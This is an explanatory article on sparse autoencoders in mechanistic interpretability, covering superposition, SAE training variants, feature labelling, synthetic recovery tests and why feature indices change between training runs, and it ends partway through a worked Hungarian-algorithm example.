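# Sparse autoencoder features as causal units, and why their indices change between training runs

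## What a feature is, and what it would mean for one to be a causal unit

A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is a neural network trained on the internal activity of another network, usually a language model, to break that activity into parts that people can study, called features. Each feature has an index, its position in the SAE's weight matrices, which researchers commonly use as its name, as in "feature 4,071". The method belongs to mechanistic interpretability, the branch of AI research that tries to explain a network's outputs by the computations inside it. Researchers still disagree about whether a second training run finds the same features and whether a given feature has any effect in the network it came from.

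### Activation vectors and directions

A language model splits text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and passes them through a stack of layers. At each layer, it has a list of numbers for each token, called an activation vector. GPT-2 Small, an old, much-studied OpenAI model, has twelve layers and 768 numbers in each vector. Image models can have an activation vector for each patch of a picture.

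In a transformer, the design behind most current language models, each layer contains attention, which moves information between token positions, and a multi-layer perceptron (MLP), which transforms the vector at a single position. In the usual account, which goes back to *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021), each component adds its output to the vector it received, and the running total is called the residual stream. Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026) express this as an equation in *Understanding AI from the Inside*. Leaving aside some rescaling steps, the residual stream at any layer equals the token's starting vector plus all the attention and MLP outputs so far. Because the total is a sum, an experimenter can subtract one term and then run the rest of the network.

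An activation vector with n numbers is also an arrow in n-dimensional space, and its direction is the way the arrow points, whatever its length. Cosine similarity measures how closely the directions of two arrows match. It is the sum of the products of their matching entries, divided by the product of their lengths. For example, the two-dimensional arrows (3, 4) and (4, 3) both have length 5, so their cosine similarity is (12 + 12) / 25 = 0.96, which means they point in nearly the same direction. The arrow (−4, 3) is at a right angle to (3, 4), so their cosine similarity is 0. Arrows that point in opposite directions have a cosine similarity of −1. Doubling (3, 4) to (6, 8) changes its length but not its direction, so all of these values stay the same.

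Much of the field assumes that a network stores a property of its input as a direction, and that the further the activation vector extends along that direction, the more strongly the property is present. This is the linear representation hypothesis. Its best-known support comes from word vectors, where "king" minus "man" plus "woman" lands near "queen". Barez and colleagues regard the hypothesis as a useful approximation that holds in some settings. It has known exceptions, such as the names of the weekdays in GPT-2, which form a circle that no single direction captures.

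### Polysemanticity and superposition

The obvious candidates for meaningful directions are the axes, one for each number in the list. In the residual stream, the choice of axes is arbitrary, since one could rotate them all and undo the rotation in the next layer's weights without changing what the model computes. The axes do matter inside an MLP, because the network applies a function such as ReLU, which sets negative numbers to zero, to each entry separately. Researchers call each of these entries a neuron. The network would be easier to interpret if each neuron stood for one thing.

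Many neurons respond to several unrelated things, which is called polysemanticity. Olah, Cammarata and colleagues (2020), in *Zoom In*, described a neuron in the image classifier InceptionV1 that responds to cat faces, the fronts of cars and cat legs. They checked whether some subtle shared property explained this and found none. The neuron responds to whiskers, furry legs and shiny bonnets. Bricken, Templeton and colleagues (2023), in *Towards Monosemanticity*, found a neuron in a small language model that responds to academic citations, English dialogue, web requests and Korean text. Polysemanticity quickly makes a network hard to explain, because if a neuron with five meanings feeds another with five meanings, the one connection between them stands for 25 possible relations. Anthropic, in *Decomposing Language Models Into Understandable Components*, noted that single neurons show no consistent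 relationship to what the network does, even though experimenters can record, silence or stimulate every neuron they like.

According to the leading explanation, the superposition hypothesis, a network stores more features than it has dimensions by giving them directions that overlap slightly. *Toy Models of Superposition* (Elhage, Hume and colleagues, 2022) demonstrates this in a small network trained to store five features of differing importance in two dimensions. When the features were active most of the time, the network gave the two most important ones perpendicular directions and dropped the other three. At 80% sparsity, meaning each feature was absent 80% of the time, it stored four features as two opposite pairs. At 90% sparsity, it stored all five as the corners of a pentagon.

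The pentagon also makes features interfere with each other. Neighbouring corners of a regular pentagon lie 72 degrees apart, a cosine similarity of 0.31. If one feature is active at strength 1, reading along a neighbour's direction therefore gives 0.31 even if the neighbour is inactive. (The two far corners read −0.81, which a ReLU removes.) Features that are rarely active rarely cause such false readings, and the false readings rarely add up, so a network can tolerate the overlap. Large spaces have room for many overlapping features. A space of n dimensions has at most n mutually perpendicular directions, but the number of almost perpendicular ones grows exponentially with n. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), a theoretical treatment of deep learning, concludes that rare features are the natural candidates for superposition, while frequent ones may need directions with less overlap.

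As Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026), in *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, write the hypothesis, an activation vector x is a weighted sum

x = a₁f₁ + a₂f₂ + … + aₘfₘ

in which the f's are the feature directions, m is much larger than the number of dimensions, and nearly all of the strengths a are zero for any one input. An SAE is an attempt to recover the f's and the a's from the x's alone.

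The superposition hypothesis remains unproven for large language models, as Barez and colleagues stress. Polysemantic neurons do not settle it, because they can arise without superposition, as a counterexample from Bricken and colleagues shows. Suppose a model has a single on-off neuron, and its data contain four equally likely, mutually exclusive features, each of which calls for a different next token. If the neuron fires for only the first feature, the model's average loss is ¾ ln 3, about 0.82. If it fires for the first two, the loss is ln 2, about 0.69. Training therefore favours the neuron that responds to two features.

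### What the word "feature" covers

Elhage and colleagues considered three definitions of a feature and were not fully satisfied with any of them. "Any function of the input" is too broad because it counts "cat plus car" as a feature alongside "cat" and "car". "Anything a person can understand" excludes anything a network might have learned that people have not discovered. They settled for defining a feature as a property that a sufficiently large network would reliably devote a neuron to, and acknowledged that this is slightly circular. Barez and colleagues define a feature as a structure in activation space whose activity both predicts a concept and is causally relevant to it.

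Under that last definition, a feature must have a causal role. An SAE feature is one unit of a trained SAE, consisting of a direction and a rule for when and how strongly that direction is active. Training selects it because it helps rebuild activation vectors from a few parts, regardless of what the network then does with those vectors, so it is not guaranteed to have a causal role. A true feature is one of the f's in the equation above, a direction the network itself is supposed to use. Researchers can compare the two directly only in synthetic data, where the experimenter has chosen the f's.

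### Three separate claims

Discussions of SAE features often conflate three claims: that a feature has an understandable label, that it reappears in another training run, and that changing it changes the network's behavior. Each claim can be true without the others, as an invented example shows.

Suppose a small model reads restaurant reviews and predicts whether the writer will go back. A researcher trains two SAEs on the same layer, identical except for the random seed, the number that fixes their random starting weights. In the first SAE, feature 12 is active only on the names of soups, so its label is obvious. The second SAE has no soup feature and instead divides soups between "starters" and "hot dishes". When the researcher removes feature 12, the model's predictions don't change, because the later layers don't use information about which dish the writer ordered.

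Feature 340 is active on various commas, line breaks and words, and nobody can describe what they have in common. The second SAE has almost the same direction at index 2,911, with a cosine similarity of 0.98. Removing this direction has no effect either. It recurs because it accounts for much of the variation in the activation vectors, and SAE training rewards features that do this.

Feature 77 is active on complaints about slow service, but also on telephone numbers and the word "Tuesday", so no label fits it. The second SAE has no similar feature and instead spreads the same information over several narrower ones. Yet adding feature 77's direction to the activations changes the prediction from "will return" to "will not return" and alters little else, while other changes of the same size don't affect the prediction. The direction happens to lie close to one that the later layers use for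 annoyance.

Real SAEs show some of the same gaps. Korznikov and colleagues held part of an SAE's weights at or near their random starting values, and such SAEs scored 0.87 on an automated test of interpretability, against 0.90 for fully trained ones. A good label is therefore weak evidence that training found anything. Zhang and Wang (2026), in *Rethinking SAE Evaluation*, examined hundreds of SAEs and found some in which the features with the largest share of total activation were systematically harder to interpret than the rest. Share of activation is not causal effect, but the result is a reason not to judge a dictionary (the full set of an SAE's directions) by its typical feature. Lamsiyah, Danilov and colleagues (2026), in *Sparse Autoencoders for Mechanistic Interpretability in NLP*, point out that a feature's recurrence does not validate the meaning someone has given it. Two runs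 use the same training data and objective, so the same mistake can appear in both.

### What "causal unit" demands

Bricken and colleagues described several of their features as "functionally specific causal units". A feature must do more than have an effect to qualify. An experimenter can intervene on a feature by removing its contribution from the activations (ablation) or by adding its direction to them (steering). If the feature is a causal unit, the result should match what its description predicted beforehand and be confined to the behaviour in question, and an arbitrary change of the same size should not produce it.

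The comparison with an arbitrary change is needed because a large enough push in any direction will disturb a network. Suppose a later component responds only to the activation vector's projection onto a direction w. Adding a push of length 10 along some direction d then moves that component's input by 10 times the cosine similarity of d and w. If d matches w, the input moves by 10. A random direction in 768 dimensions typically has a cosine similarity with w of about 1/√768, or 0.036, in magnitude, so it moves the input by about 0.4. Real networks are nonlinear and have many components, so the actual gap between a feature's effect and a random direction's has to be measured. If feature 77 flips the verdict and a hundred random pushes of equal length flip it just as often, the experiment has shown only that pushes of that length can flip the verdict.

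Such a test gives somewhat independent evidence about a feature, because SAE training doesn't use the network's output. One of Bricken and colleagues' conditions for a useful decomposition is that a feature's downstream effects should agree with the description drawn from the inputs that activate it. For example, turning up a feature that is active on Korean text should push the model's output towards Korean.

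A feature can pass the test even if the model doesn't normally use it. Lamsiyah and colleagues describe a case from Makelov, Lange and Nanda (2024) in which a direction combined two components. One tracked the concept but had no connection to the output, and the other could change the output but was normally inactive. Transferring activity along the combined direction changed the model's answer through a pathway the model had not been using. The opposite error is also possible, since a second pathway may take over when an experimenter removes a feature the network does use. So a controlled intervention supports a claim about the effects of that intervention, but a claim about how the network normally works needs further evidence.

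### A complete list, or one decomposition among several

Much of this work was motivated by the hope that features are the fundamental unit of neural networks and that analogous features form across different models. Olah and colleagues proposed both claims and labelled them speculative. If they are right, a network has a definite list of features, and a good enough method would find it. A feature's index would then be an arbitrary and harmless detail of how the list was ordered. Bricken and colleagues left open whether networks are really composed of features or whether features are a convenient description after the fact, though they took their findings of similar features in different models as a sign that networks really are composed of them.

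In *Sparse Autoencoders Do Not Find Canonical Units of Analysis*, Leask, Bussmann and colleagues (2025) argue that SAE features are not canonical units, which they define as unique, complete and atomic. Atomic units are those that do not break down into smaller ones. To test completeness, they inserted features from larger SAEs into smaller ones trained on the same layer of GPT-2 Small. Some insertions improved the reconstruction, so the smaller SAE had been missing information. For instance, an SAE with 1,536 features had one for the phrase "make sure", but the nearest directions in an SAE with 768 features had a cosine similarity to it of only about 0.3.

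Larger dictionaries do not solve this problem, because training an SAE to use few active features can push it to merge simple features into compounds. For example, if each picture in a dataset shows one of three colours and one of three shapes, six features describe the data completely, with two active per picture, such as "blue" and "square". Nine features, one per combination, need only one active per picture. That is sparser, so a large SAE may learn "blue square" and lose the simpler features. Leask and colleagues looked for such compounds by training a second SAE on the directions of the first. It split a feature for Einstein into features for science, famous people, Germany and a few others, including words starting with a capital E. The second SAE accounted for about 55% of the variation in the first one's directions, so the breakdown is real but partial. The work covers two language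 models and no very large SAEs.

Zhang and Wang still judge dictionaries against an ideal in which features and concepts match one-to-one, no concept is missing, no units are dead, and only a few features are active on any input. They add that these conditions are necessary but not sufficient for causal use, which also depends on whether later layers use the feature in that context. Leask and colleagues advise researchers to choose dictionary size according to the task and to try several sizes.

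A feature can be a causal unit without being canonical. "Blue square" is a compound feature that another SAE may well not contain, but increasing its activation could still reliably make a network's output describe a blue square while changing little else. On the pragmatic view, that is a legitimate finding about one direction in one trained dictionary. It doesn't establish that the network has a "blue square" component, or that a dictionary trained from another seed would contain the same feature.

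## How a sparse autoencoder finds candidate features without labels

Researchers train a sparse autoencoder on a very large number of activation vectors, adjusting its weights until it can rebuild each vector from a few directions. Nobody specifies these directions in advance. Together, they form a dictionary of candidate features.

### Collecting the activations

The researcher picks a model and a place in it, runs ordinary text through the model, and records the activation vector at that place for every token. The model's weights stay fixed throughout. In *Scaling and evaluating sparse autoencoders*, Gao, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2024) trained SAEs on the residual streams of GPT-2 Small and GPT-4. They chose a layer near the end of each network (five-sixths of the way through GPT-4), where they expected to find many features without too much specialisation for predicting the next token.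 They rescaled every vector to length 1 so that long vectors would not count for more than short ones.

Training an SAE takes a large amount of text. In *BatchTopK Sparse Autoencoders*, Bussmann, Leask and Nanda (2024) trained each SAE on a billion tokens, and Gao and colleagues used 40 billion for their largest one, which has 16 million features.

### Encoding and decoding

An SAE turns an activation vector x into a code z, and then turns the code back into an approximation of x, written x̂:

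z = σ(W_enc x + b_enc)

x̂ = W_dec z + b_dec

W_enc is a grid of numbers with one row per feature. Multiplying it by x gives the dot product of each row with x. To compute a dot product, multiply the matching entries and add the results. The dot product is large when x extends far along the row's direction. Adding the feature's bias, its entry in b_enc, gives the feature's pre-activation. The function σ then sets most pre-activations to zero, and the rest are the feature strengths.

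Each column of W_dec is one feature's decoder direction. The decoder multiplies each direction by its feature's strength, sums the results, and adds a constant vector, b_dec.

The dictionary usually has many more features than the activation vector has numbers. Bricken and colleagues decomposed a layer of 512 neurons into more than 4,000 features, and Korznikov and colleagues used 73,728 features for the 2,304 numbers in a vector of Gemma-2-2B, a small open model from Google. An SAE this large could rebuild its input perfectly without learning anything, by using two features for each number in the vector, one for its positive values and one for its negative values. A strict limit on active features prevents this, because copying the input this way takes about as many active features as the vector has numbers.

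The usual training loss therefore has two terms:

loss = ‖x − x̂‖² + λS(z)

The first term is the squared error, which is the sum of the squared entries of x − x̂. The second is a penalty S on codes with too much activity, and λ sets its weight. Some designs drop the penalty and limit the number of active features directly. Each training step uses a batch of activation vectors to compute the gradient, which is how a tiny change in each weight would change the loss. It then moves every weight a small step in the direction that lowers the loss, and the process repeats with the next batch.

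Training an SAE requires no labels. An ordinary detector for Korean text would learn from passages marked "Korean" or "not Korean", but an SAE learns by reconstructing its own input with few active features. Sparsity partly replaces the guidance that labels would give, based on a guess that the network's real features are rarely active, so a description with few active parts is more likely to use the right ones. People still choose the layer, the text, the dictionary size and the degree of sparsity, and they can use labels afterwards as a check. Gao and colleagues assembled 61 labelled datasets on properties such as sentiment and language, and tested whether any single feature predicted each label.

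### An example by hand

Suppose activation vectors have only two numbers, and an SAE has three features with decoder directions (1, 0), (0, 1) and (0.6, 0.8), each of length 1. Let the encoder rows equal the decoder directions and let all the biases be zero. For the input x = (3, 4), the pre-activations are

1 × 3 + 0 × 4 = 3

0 × 3 + 1 × 4 = 4

0.6 × 3 + 0.8 × 4 = 5

If σ is ReLU, all three pre-activations stay unchanged because none is negative. The decoder then gives 3(1, 0) + 4(0, 1) + 5(0.6, 0.8) = (6, 8), which is twice the input because it reconstructs x once along the two axes and again along the diagonal. The squared error is 3² + 4² = 25. If σ is instead TopK with k = 1, which keeps only the largest pre-activation, the code is (0, 0, 5). The decoder then gives 5(0.6, 0.8) = (3, 4), and the error is zero.

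The code (3, 4, 0) would also rebuild x exactly, but it has two active features and k = 1 allows only one. Suppose the network made x by adding 3 units of one feature to 4 units of another. The SAE would still reconstruct x perfectly, but its code would contain one feature that the network doesn't have and neither of the two that the network used.

### Keeping the code sparse

In the older design, which Bricken and colleagues used, σ is ReLU and the penalty is the sum of the feature strengths, known as the L1 norm. This penalty falls smoothly as the strengths fall, so it gives a gradient for training. Penalising the number of active features, known as L0, would be more natural, but that count gives no gradient because it doesn't change until a strength reaches zero. In the example, the L1 penalty is 7 for the code (3, 4, 0) and 5 for (0, 0, 5), so using the diagonal feature again gives the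 lower penalty.

The L1 penalty also makes feature strengths too low. Suppose only the diagonal feature is active on x = (3, 4), with strength z, and λ = 1. The loss is (5 − z)² + z, which is lowest at z = 4.5. The reconstruction is then (2.7, 3.6), 10% shorter than the input, even though the SAE has the right direction.

Training can also lower the penalty without making the code any sparser. If the decoder direction doubles in length to (1.2, 1.6) and the strength halves to 2.5, the reconstruction stays the same and the penalty drops by half. Repeating this would shrink the penalty to almost nothing. Bricken and colleagues prevented this by holding every decoder direction at length 1. Another fix multiplies each strength by the length of its direction before adding the results, so the stretched version has a penalty of 2.5 × 2 = 5, as before. TopK SAEs have no sparsity penalty, but Gao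 and colleagues kept the unit-length rule because it slightly reduced the error.

TopK keeps the k largest pre-activations for each token and sets the others to zero. The loss is then just the squared error, so no penalty pushes the feature strengths down. The researcher also sets the number of active features directly instead of searching for a λ that produces it. Gao and colleagues found that, at equal sparsity, TopK reconstructed activations better than ReLU with L1, and that the gap widened with dictionary size. The drawback is that every token gets the same k, regardless of how much its activation vector contains.

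BatchTopK relaxes this by keeping the n × k largest pre-activations across a batch of n tokens, so the average is still k per token but individual tokens can have more or fewer. Bussmann and colleagues found that their SAE for GPT-2 Small used a single feature on some tokens and more than 80 on others. Many of the single-feature cases were the marker that opens a text, where there is little to encode. Selecting across a batch makes a token's code depend on the other tokens processed with it. To avoid this, Bussmann and colleagues replaced the selection after training with one fixed threshold, estimated by averaging the smallest surviving activation over a number of batches. *Persistent Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) uses the same procedure.

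The JumpReLU autoencoder in *Jumping Ahead* (Rajamanoharan, Lieberum and colleagues, 2024) has a separate threshold for each feature, learned during training. A pre-activation below the threshold becomes zero, and one above it passes through unchanged.

The hand example shows what a JumpReLU threshold adds when the encoder rows differ from the decoder directions, as they usually do. Suppose the first feature has the row (1, −0.75) and the second has the row (−4/3, 1). Both rows are at right angles to (0.6, 0.8), so both features have a pre-activation of 0 on (3, 4), and the diagonal feature rebuilds that input alone. The first feature still gets 3 on (3, 0), and the second still gets 4 on (0, 4). But the diagonal feature has a pre-activation of 1.8 on (3, 0) and 3.2 on (0, 4), where it should be inactive. With ReLU, removing both false activations by changing the feature's bias requires lowering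 it by at least 3.2, which also cuts the feature's activation on (3, 4) from 5 to 1.8 or less. A JumpReLU threshold of 3.5 removes both false activations and keeps the activation of 5, so the SAE rebuilds all three inputs exactly.

Thresholds are hard to train because, for any one input, a tiny change in a threshold almost never changes which features are active. The change does have an effect when averaged over many inputs, since some pre-activations lie right at the threshold. Rajamanoharan and colleagues estimate this average effect from the pre-activations that fall within a narrow window around the threshold. Raising the threshold turns off the features in these borderline cases. Each feature turned off makes the reconstruction a little worse but reduces the penalty by λ, because the penalty is λ times the number of active features. The threshold stops moving where these two effects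 balance.

In Bussmann and colleagues' comparison, BatchTopK had lower squared error than TopK and JumpReLU on both GPT-2 Small and Gemma 2 2B. On Gemma, though, JumpReLU usually degraded the model's predictions less when the reconstruction replaced the original activations. The researchers did not test whether people could interpret the features.

### Dead features

Some features stop activating during training and never recover. In a TopK SAE, this happens because a feature outside the top k adds nothing to the reconstruction, so the squared error gives no gradient for changing its weights. Gao and colleagues counted a feature as dead if it had not activated for 10 million tokens. Without countermeasures, up to 90% of the features in their SAEs died. In an earlier SAE from Anthropic, only 12 million of the 34 million features were alive.

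To reduce the number of dead features, Gao and colleagues initialized each encoder row parallel to its decoder direction and added an auxiliary loss that trains the dead features. They used the dead features with the largest pre-activations (typically 512 of them) to build an approximation ê of the error left by the live features, e = x − x̂. They then added ‖e − ê‖² to the main loss with a small weight, typically 1/32. For example, if the live features reconstruct (3, 4) as (3, 0), the error is (0, 4), and training moves the dead features towards producing (0, 4). Once a dead feature's activation is large enough to enter the top k, the main loss trains it again. With both changes, only 7% of the features in the 16-million-feature SAE were dead, and the auxiliary loss increased computation by about 10%.

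The technique is still in use, though the number of inactive steps after which a feature counts as dead varies. *Subspace-Aware Sparse Autoencoders for Effective Mechanistic Interpretability* (2026) uses 100 training steps for GPT-2 and 1,000 for Mistral, a larger model. It also holds the leftover error fixed while the dead features learn to match it, so training cannot lower the auxiliary loss by changing what the live features leave over.

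A feature can also look dead because the text doesn't contain what activates it. In *Automatically Interpreting Millions of Features in Large Language Models*, Paulo, Mallen and colleagues (2024) ran 10 million tokens of web text through an SAE for Gemma 2 9B with 131,000 features. On average, 15% of the features in a layer were never active. On text closer to the SAE's training data, the figure was 1%.

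### Rebuilding activations and preserving behaviour

Squared error counts every part of an activation vector equally, whether or not the later layers use it. Researchers can also replace the original activations with the reconstruction and measure how much worse the network's predictions become. When Gao and colleagues did this with GPT-4 and their largest SAE, the predictions dropped to the level of a model trained with 10% of GPT-4's training compute. A more common measure gives the same SAE a nearly perfect score of 98.2%, because it compares this damage with the damage from setting all the activations to zero. Zeroing them harms the predictions so much that almost any reconstruction scores well.

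Braun, Taylor and colleagues (2024) argue in *Identifying Functionally Important Features with End-to-End Sparse Dictionary Learning* that ordinary SAE training has the wrong goal, because it may capture the structure of the dataset more than the computations of the network. Their alternative, end-to-end training, inserts the SAE's output into the frozen network and penalises the difference between the network's new predictions and its original ones. They compared SAEs for GPT-2 Small that degraded the model's predictions by about the same amount. The ordinary SAE needed 69 active features per token, compared with 28 for the end-to-end SAE. A good part of what an ordinary SAE encodes therefore has little effect on the model's predictions.

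End-to-end training also has a weakness. The inserted activations led to quite different activations in later layers, even though the final predictions were similar, so the features may affect the predictions through a path the network doesn't normally use. Braun and colleagues therefore trained a third version that also had to match the original activations in later layers, and it needed 37 active features per token. Both end-to-end versions took 2 to 3.5 times as long to train as the ordinary one.

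### How a feature gets a name

A newly trained feature has an index but no description. To describe it, a researcher runs text through the model and the SAE and collects passages that activate the feature, often those that activate it most strongly. Because there are thousands or millions of features, researchers usually ask a language model what the passages have in common. Paulo and colleagues showed Llama 3.1 70B, an open model from Meta, 40 passages of 32 tokens for each feature, with the activating tokens highlighted. They put the cost at about $200 per million features.

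A feature's description depends on which passages are used to write it. Paulo and colleagues found that using only the strongest examples tends to produce a specific description that fits those examples but misses the weaker activations. Sampling passages evenly across all activation strengths can produce a description too broad to be informative. Some features are also hard to describe by their inputs. One feature in an SAE for Gemma 2 9B makes the model produce words related to reputation, but Paulo and colleagues found no simple description of the text that activates it.

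Researchers then test the description on passages that were not used to write it. In a detection test, a language model receives the description and a mix of passages, and tries to pick out those that activate the feature. Korznikov and colleagues gave GPT-4o-mini 50 activating and 50 non-activating passages per feature and used its accuracy as the score, so guessing would score about 0.5. In a related test, called fuzzing, the model judges whether highlighted tokens are the ones that activate the feature. A description that names the right word but omits the context in which that word activates the feature can score well on fuzzing and badly on detection.

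These tests replaced an older one, simulation, in which a language model predicts the feature's strength on every token and the score is the correlation with the true strengths. Simulation takes a lot of compute, and researchers usually ran it on samples that overrepresented strongly activating text, which lets overly broad descriptions score well. Gao and colleagues cite a feature that is active at the end of "don't stop" and "can't stop". The description "the word stop" scored well, even though the feature is inactive on most uses of the word.

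Detection also includes non-activating passages, but an even split between the two kinds can make a description seem more precise than it is. According to Paulo and colleagues, a feature is active in fewer than 0.01% of contexts. Suppose a description lets the judge classify 90% of both kinds of passage correctly, for a score of 0.9. In 10,000 ordinary passages, about one activates the feature, and the judge will probably find it, but it will also wrongly pick out about 1,000 others. A score of 0.9 therefore shows that the description is related to the feature, but the description could still be far too broad. Lamsiyah and colleagues recommend using harder negatives, such as non-activating passages that closely resemble the activating ones, and checking whether the same description fits unrelated features equally well.

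In *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*, Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026) found that features that recur across random seeds have higher detection scores. They also found that the labels of non-recurring features mention word fragments more often.

### Testing recovery on synthetic data

Low error and high sparsity together don't guarantee that an SAE has found the right features. Gao and colleagues describe an extreme case in which an SAE with unlimited features and k = 1 could assign a separate direction to every possible activation vector. It would be as sparse as possible and make no errors, but its dictionary would contain no information about how the activations are built.

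Korznikov and colleagues tested a more realistic case with synthetic data, where they knew the true features. These were 3,200 random directions in a 100-dimensional space. Each activation vector was a sum of about 20 of them, with strengths that varied moderately around 1. They then trained four kinds of SAE (TopK, BatchTopK, JumpReLU and Matryoshka, which organises features into nested groups). They gave all four the correct dictionary size, 3,200, and the correct target of 20 active features, neither of which is known when training an SAE on a real model's activations.

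The reconstruction score was explained variance, which is 1 minus the ratio of the SAE's average squared error to the average squared error from always guessing the average vector. A true feature counted as recovered if at least one decoder direction had a cosine similarity to it above 0.8.

| Feature frequencies | Explained variance | True features recovered |
|---|---|---|
| Equal | About 0.67 for BatchTopK, JumpReLU and Matryoshka | TopK 99.9%; BatchTopK 3 of 3,200; JumpReLU and Matryoshka almost none |
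| Uneven | About 0.71 for all four | TopK 43%; the other three 7–9% |

In the equal setting, every true feature was active on 0.625% of the vectors. BatchTopK recovered almost none of these features, even though researchers would normally consider its explained variance fairly good. Korznikov and colleagues suggest that TopK did better because its fixed limit on every vector leaves less room for alternative solutions.

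The uneven setting is closer to language, where some things come up constantly and most hardly ever do. Feature frequencies ranged from about one vector in 16 to about one in 316,000. The SAEs recovered almost only frequent features, because missing the most frequent feature adds to the error about 20,000 times as often as missing the rarest. The loss therefore barely penalizes missing rare features, though these may be the ones a researcher most wants to find.

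TopK's near-perfect score in the equal setting is weaker support for TopK than it looks. Lamsiyah and colleagues cite a smaller synthetic experiment in which TopK recovered 98.4% of 128 true features at k = 20 but only 23.4% at k = 50. For a real language model, nobody knows the right k, and it probably differs from token to token. On real activations, Korznikov and colleagues found that TopK SAEs with partly frozen random weights performed nearly as well as fully trained ones, and they concluded that TopK's success on synthetic data was due to the simple setup.

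It is less clear how well the low percentages generalize to SAEs for language models. Korznikov and colleagues made their true features independent of each other, whereas real features are correlated, and they argue that more realism would only make the task harder. They also ran the four designs on SynthSAEBench, a synthetic benchmark with correlated features, and got a similar pattern. At k = 100, BatchTopK had an explained variance of 0.89, but the average cosine similarity between a true feature and its best match was 0.49. TopK's average similarity was 0.83.

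The synthetic data were unusually hard in one respect, though. Random directions in 100 dimensions typically have a cosine similarity of about 0.1 in magnitude, so 20 active features together produce a typical false reading of nearly 0.5 on an absent feature. With more than 3,000 absent features, dozens will by chance read as strongly as the ones that are present, even for an encoder that has the true directions. The same rough estimate for 160 active features in Gemma-2-2B's 2,304 dimensions gives false readings of about 0.26, which are much easier to screen out. The recovery rates of 7–9% may therefore not carry over to real models. But explained variance is still an unreliable guide to recovery in those models. It was 0.71 both for SAEs that had recovered 43% of the true features and for SAEs that had recovered fewer than 10%, and the recovery rate itself can't be measured in a real model.

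## Why a feature's number means nothing in another training run

Paulo and Belrose (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, trained two SAEs on Pythia-160M, a small open language model. Both were trained on the same text in the same order, and only their random starting weights differed. In the first SAE, feature 1,817 is active on adverbs of frequency such as "often" and "sometimes". The second SAE has nearly the same feature at index 66, with a cosine similarity of 0.97. Feature 12,314 in the first SAE, which is active on abbreviated country names in citations of US Supreme Court cases, appears to have no counterpart in the second. The feature paired with it, number 6,024, is active on characters inside longer words, and the similarity is only 0.10.

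### Reordering a dictionary changes nothing

An SAE's reconstruction is a constant plus a sum with one term per feature, and the order of the terms doesn't affect the sum. Shuffling the features, while keeping each one's encoder row, bias and decoder direction together, therefore leaves every reconstruction unchanged. The sparsity part of the loss also stays the same, because the L1 penalty is a sum over features, L0 is a count, and TopK keeps the k largest pre-activations regardless of position. Because of this permutation symmetry, the loss doesn't determine which feature gets which number.

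Renumbering an SAE's features preserves its output only if the encoder and decoder are reordered in the same way. In the earlier three-feature SAE, the diagonal direction (0.6, 0.8) had index 3, and with k = 1 the code for the input (3, 4) was (0, 0, 5). Swapping features 1 and 3 in both matrices changes the code to (5, 0, 0), which still decodes to (3, 4). Swapping only the encoder rows also gives the code (5, 0, 0), but the 5 now multiplies the direction (1, 0), so the output is (5, 0).

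Training doesn't favor any particular numbering of the features. Each step updates a feature's weights according to what the feature contributes, regardless of its index, so shuffling the features at the start produces the same SAE with its features shuffled in the same way. Random initialization draws every feature's weights from the same distribution, so all numberings are equally likely. If two runs learned exactly the same features in independent random orders, on average one feature would have the same index in both, however large the dictionary.

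Matryoshka SAEs are a partial exception, because their loss treats the nested groups of features differently. Ghosh, Mathai and colleagues (2026), in *Diminishing Returns of Data in Sparse Autoencoders*, trained some with five groups, the smallest holding 1/32 of the features. In a dictionary of 16,384 features, one among the first 512 therefore belongs to the group that must also reconstruct activations without the others, but its position within that group is still arbitrary.

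### Rescaling, and what unit length removes

A ReLU SAE also has a scaling symmetry. Multiplying a feature's encoder row and bias by a positive number s and dividing its decoder direction by s leaves the reconstruction unchanged. Without the unit-length rule, this symmetry would let training shrink the L1 penalty by stretching the decoder directions. Paulo and Belrose note that the rule removes this freedom, since only s = 1 keeps the length.

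In a TopK SAE, rescaling a single feature can change the function, because it can change which features make the top k. On the input (3, 0), the feature along the first axis has a pre-activation of 3 and the diagonal feature has one of 1.8. Doubling the diagonal feature's row raises its pre-activation to 3.6, so with k = 1 it displaces the correct feature, and the reconstruction becomes (1.08, 1.44).

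Some designs keep the scaling symmetry. *Position* (Song, Muhamed and colleagues, 2025), a paper arguing that the field should prioritize consistent features, uses a standard SAE that replaces the unit-length rule with the length-weighted penalty described earlier. Rescaling then leaves the whole loss unchanged, so the lengths in the finished dictionary carry no information by themselves. Comparisons between dictionaries therefore usually use cosine similarity, which ignores length.

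### Renumbered features and different features

Song and colleagues define an ideal they call strong feature consistency. Two dictionaries have it if some reordering π pairs every direction aᵢ in one with a direction in the other that differs only by a scaling factor:

aᵢ = λᵢ a′_π(i), with λᵢ ≠ 0

If the two runs have learned the same directions, a researcher who finds the renumbering π can translate any index from one SAE to the other. They can also reuse the labels after checking that the matched features are active on the same inputs. If some features in one SAE have no counterpart in the other, no renumbering will match them.

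Real dictionaries never agree exactly, so researchers look for the best available pairing and then measure how good it is. They start with a table of the cosine similarity between every direction in SAE A and every direction in SAE B. Here is an invented one for two dictionaries of three features:

| | B1 | B2 | B3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| A1 | 0.10 | 0.95 | 0.20 |
| A2 | 0.15 | 0.80 | 0.60 |
| A3 | 0.92 | 0.05 | 0.10 |

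The table has a 0.95 and a 0.92 off the diagonal, so some features in the two dictionaries match closely but have different indices. Comparing only features with the same index would miss these matches, and the diagonal's average of 0.33 would suggest that the dictionaries are quite different.

### One-to-one matching

One-to-one matching pairs each feature in A with a different feature in B and chooses the pairing with the highest total similarity. With three features, there are six possible pairings. Keeping the indices as they are gives a total of 0.10 + 0.80 + 0.10 = 1.00. The best pairing is 1→2, 2→3, 3→1, with a total of 0.95 + 0.60 + 0.92 = 2.47, so every feature's index changes. The second-best pairing matches A2 with its closest direction, B2, but this leaves A1 with B3, at a similarity of 0.20, and the total drops to 1.92.

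Trying every pairing is hopeless for thousands of features. The Hungarian algorithm, which the mathematician Harold Kuhn published in 1955, finds the best one without doing so. It works with costs, here 1 minus the cosine similarity, and relies on the fact that subtracting a constant from a whole row or column lowers the cost of every complete pairing by the same amount. The best pairing therefore stays the best. In the example, the costs are

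0.90, 0.05, 0.80

0.85, 0.20, 0.40

0.08, 0.95, 0.90

Subtracting the smallest entry of each row, and then the smallest entry of each column, leaves

0.85, 0, 0.55

0.65, 0, 0

0, 0.87, 0.62

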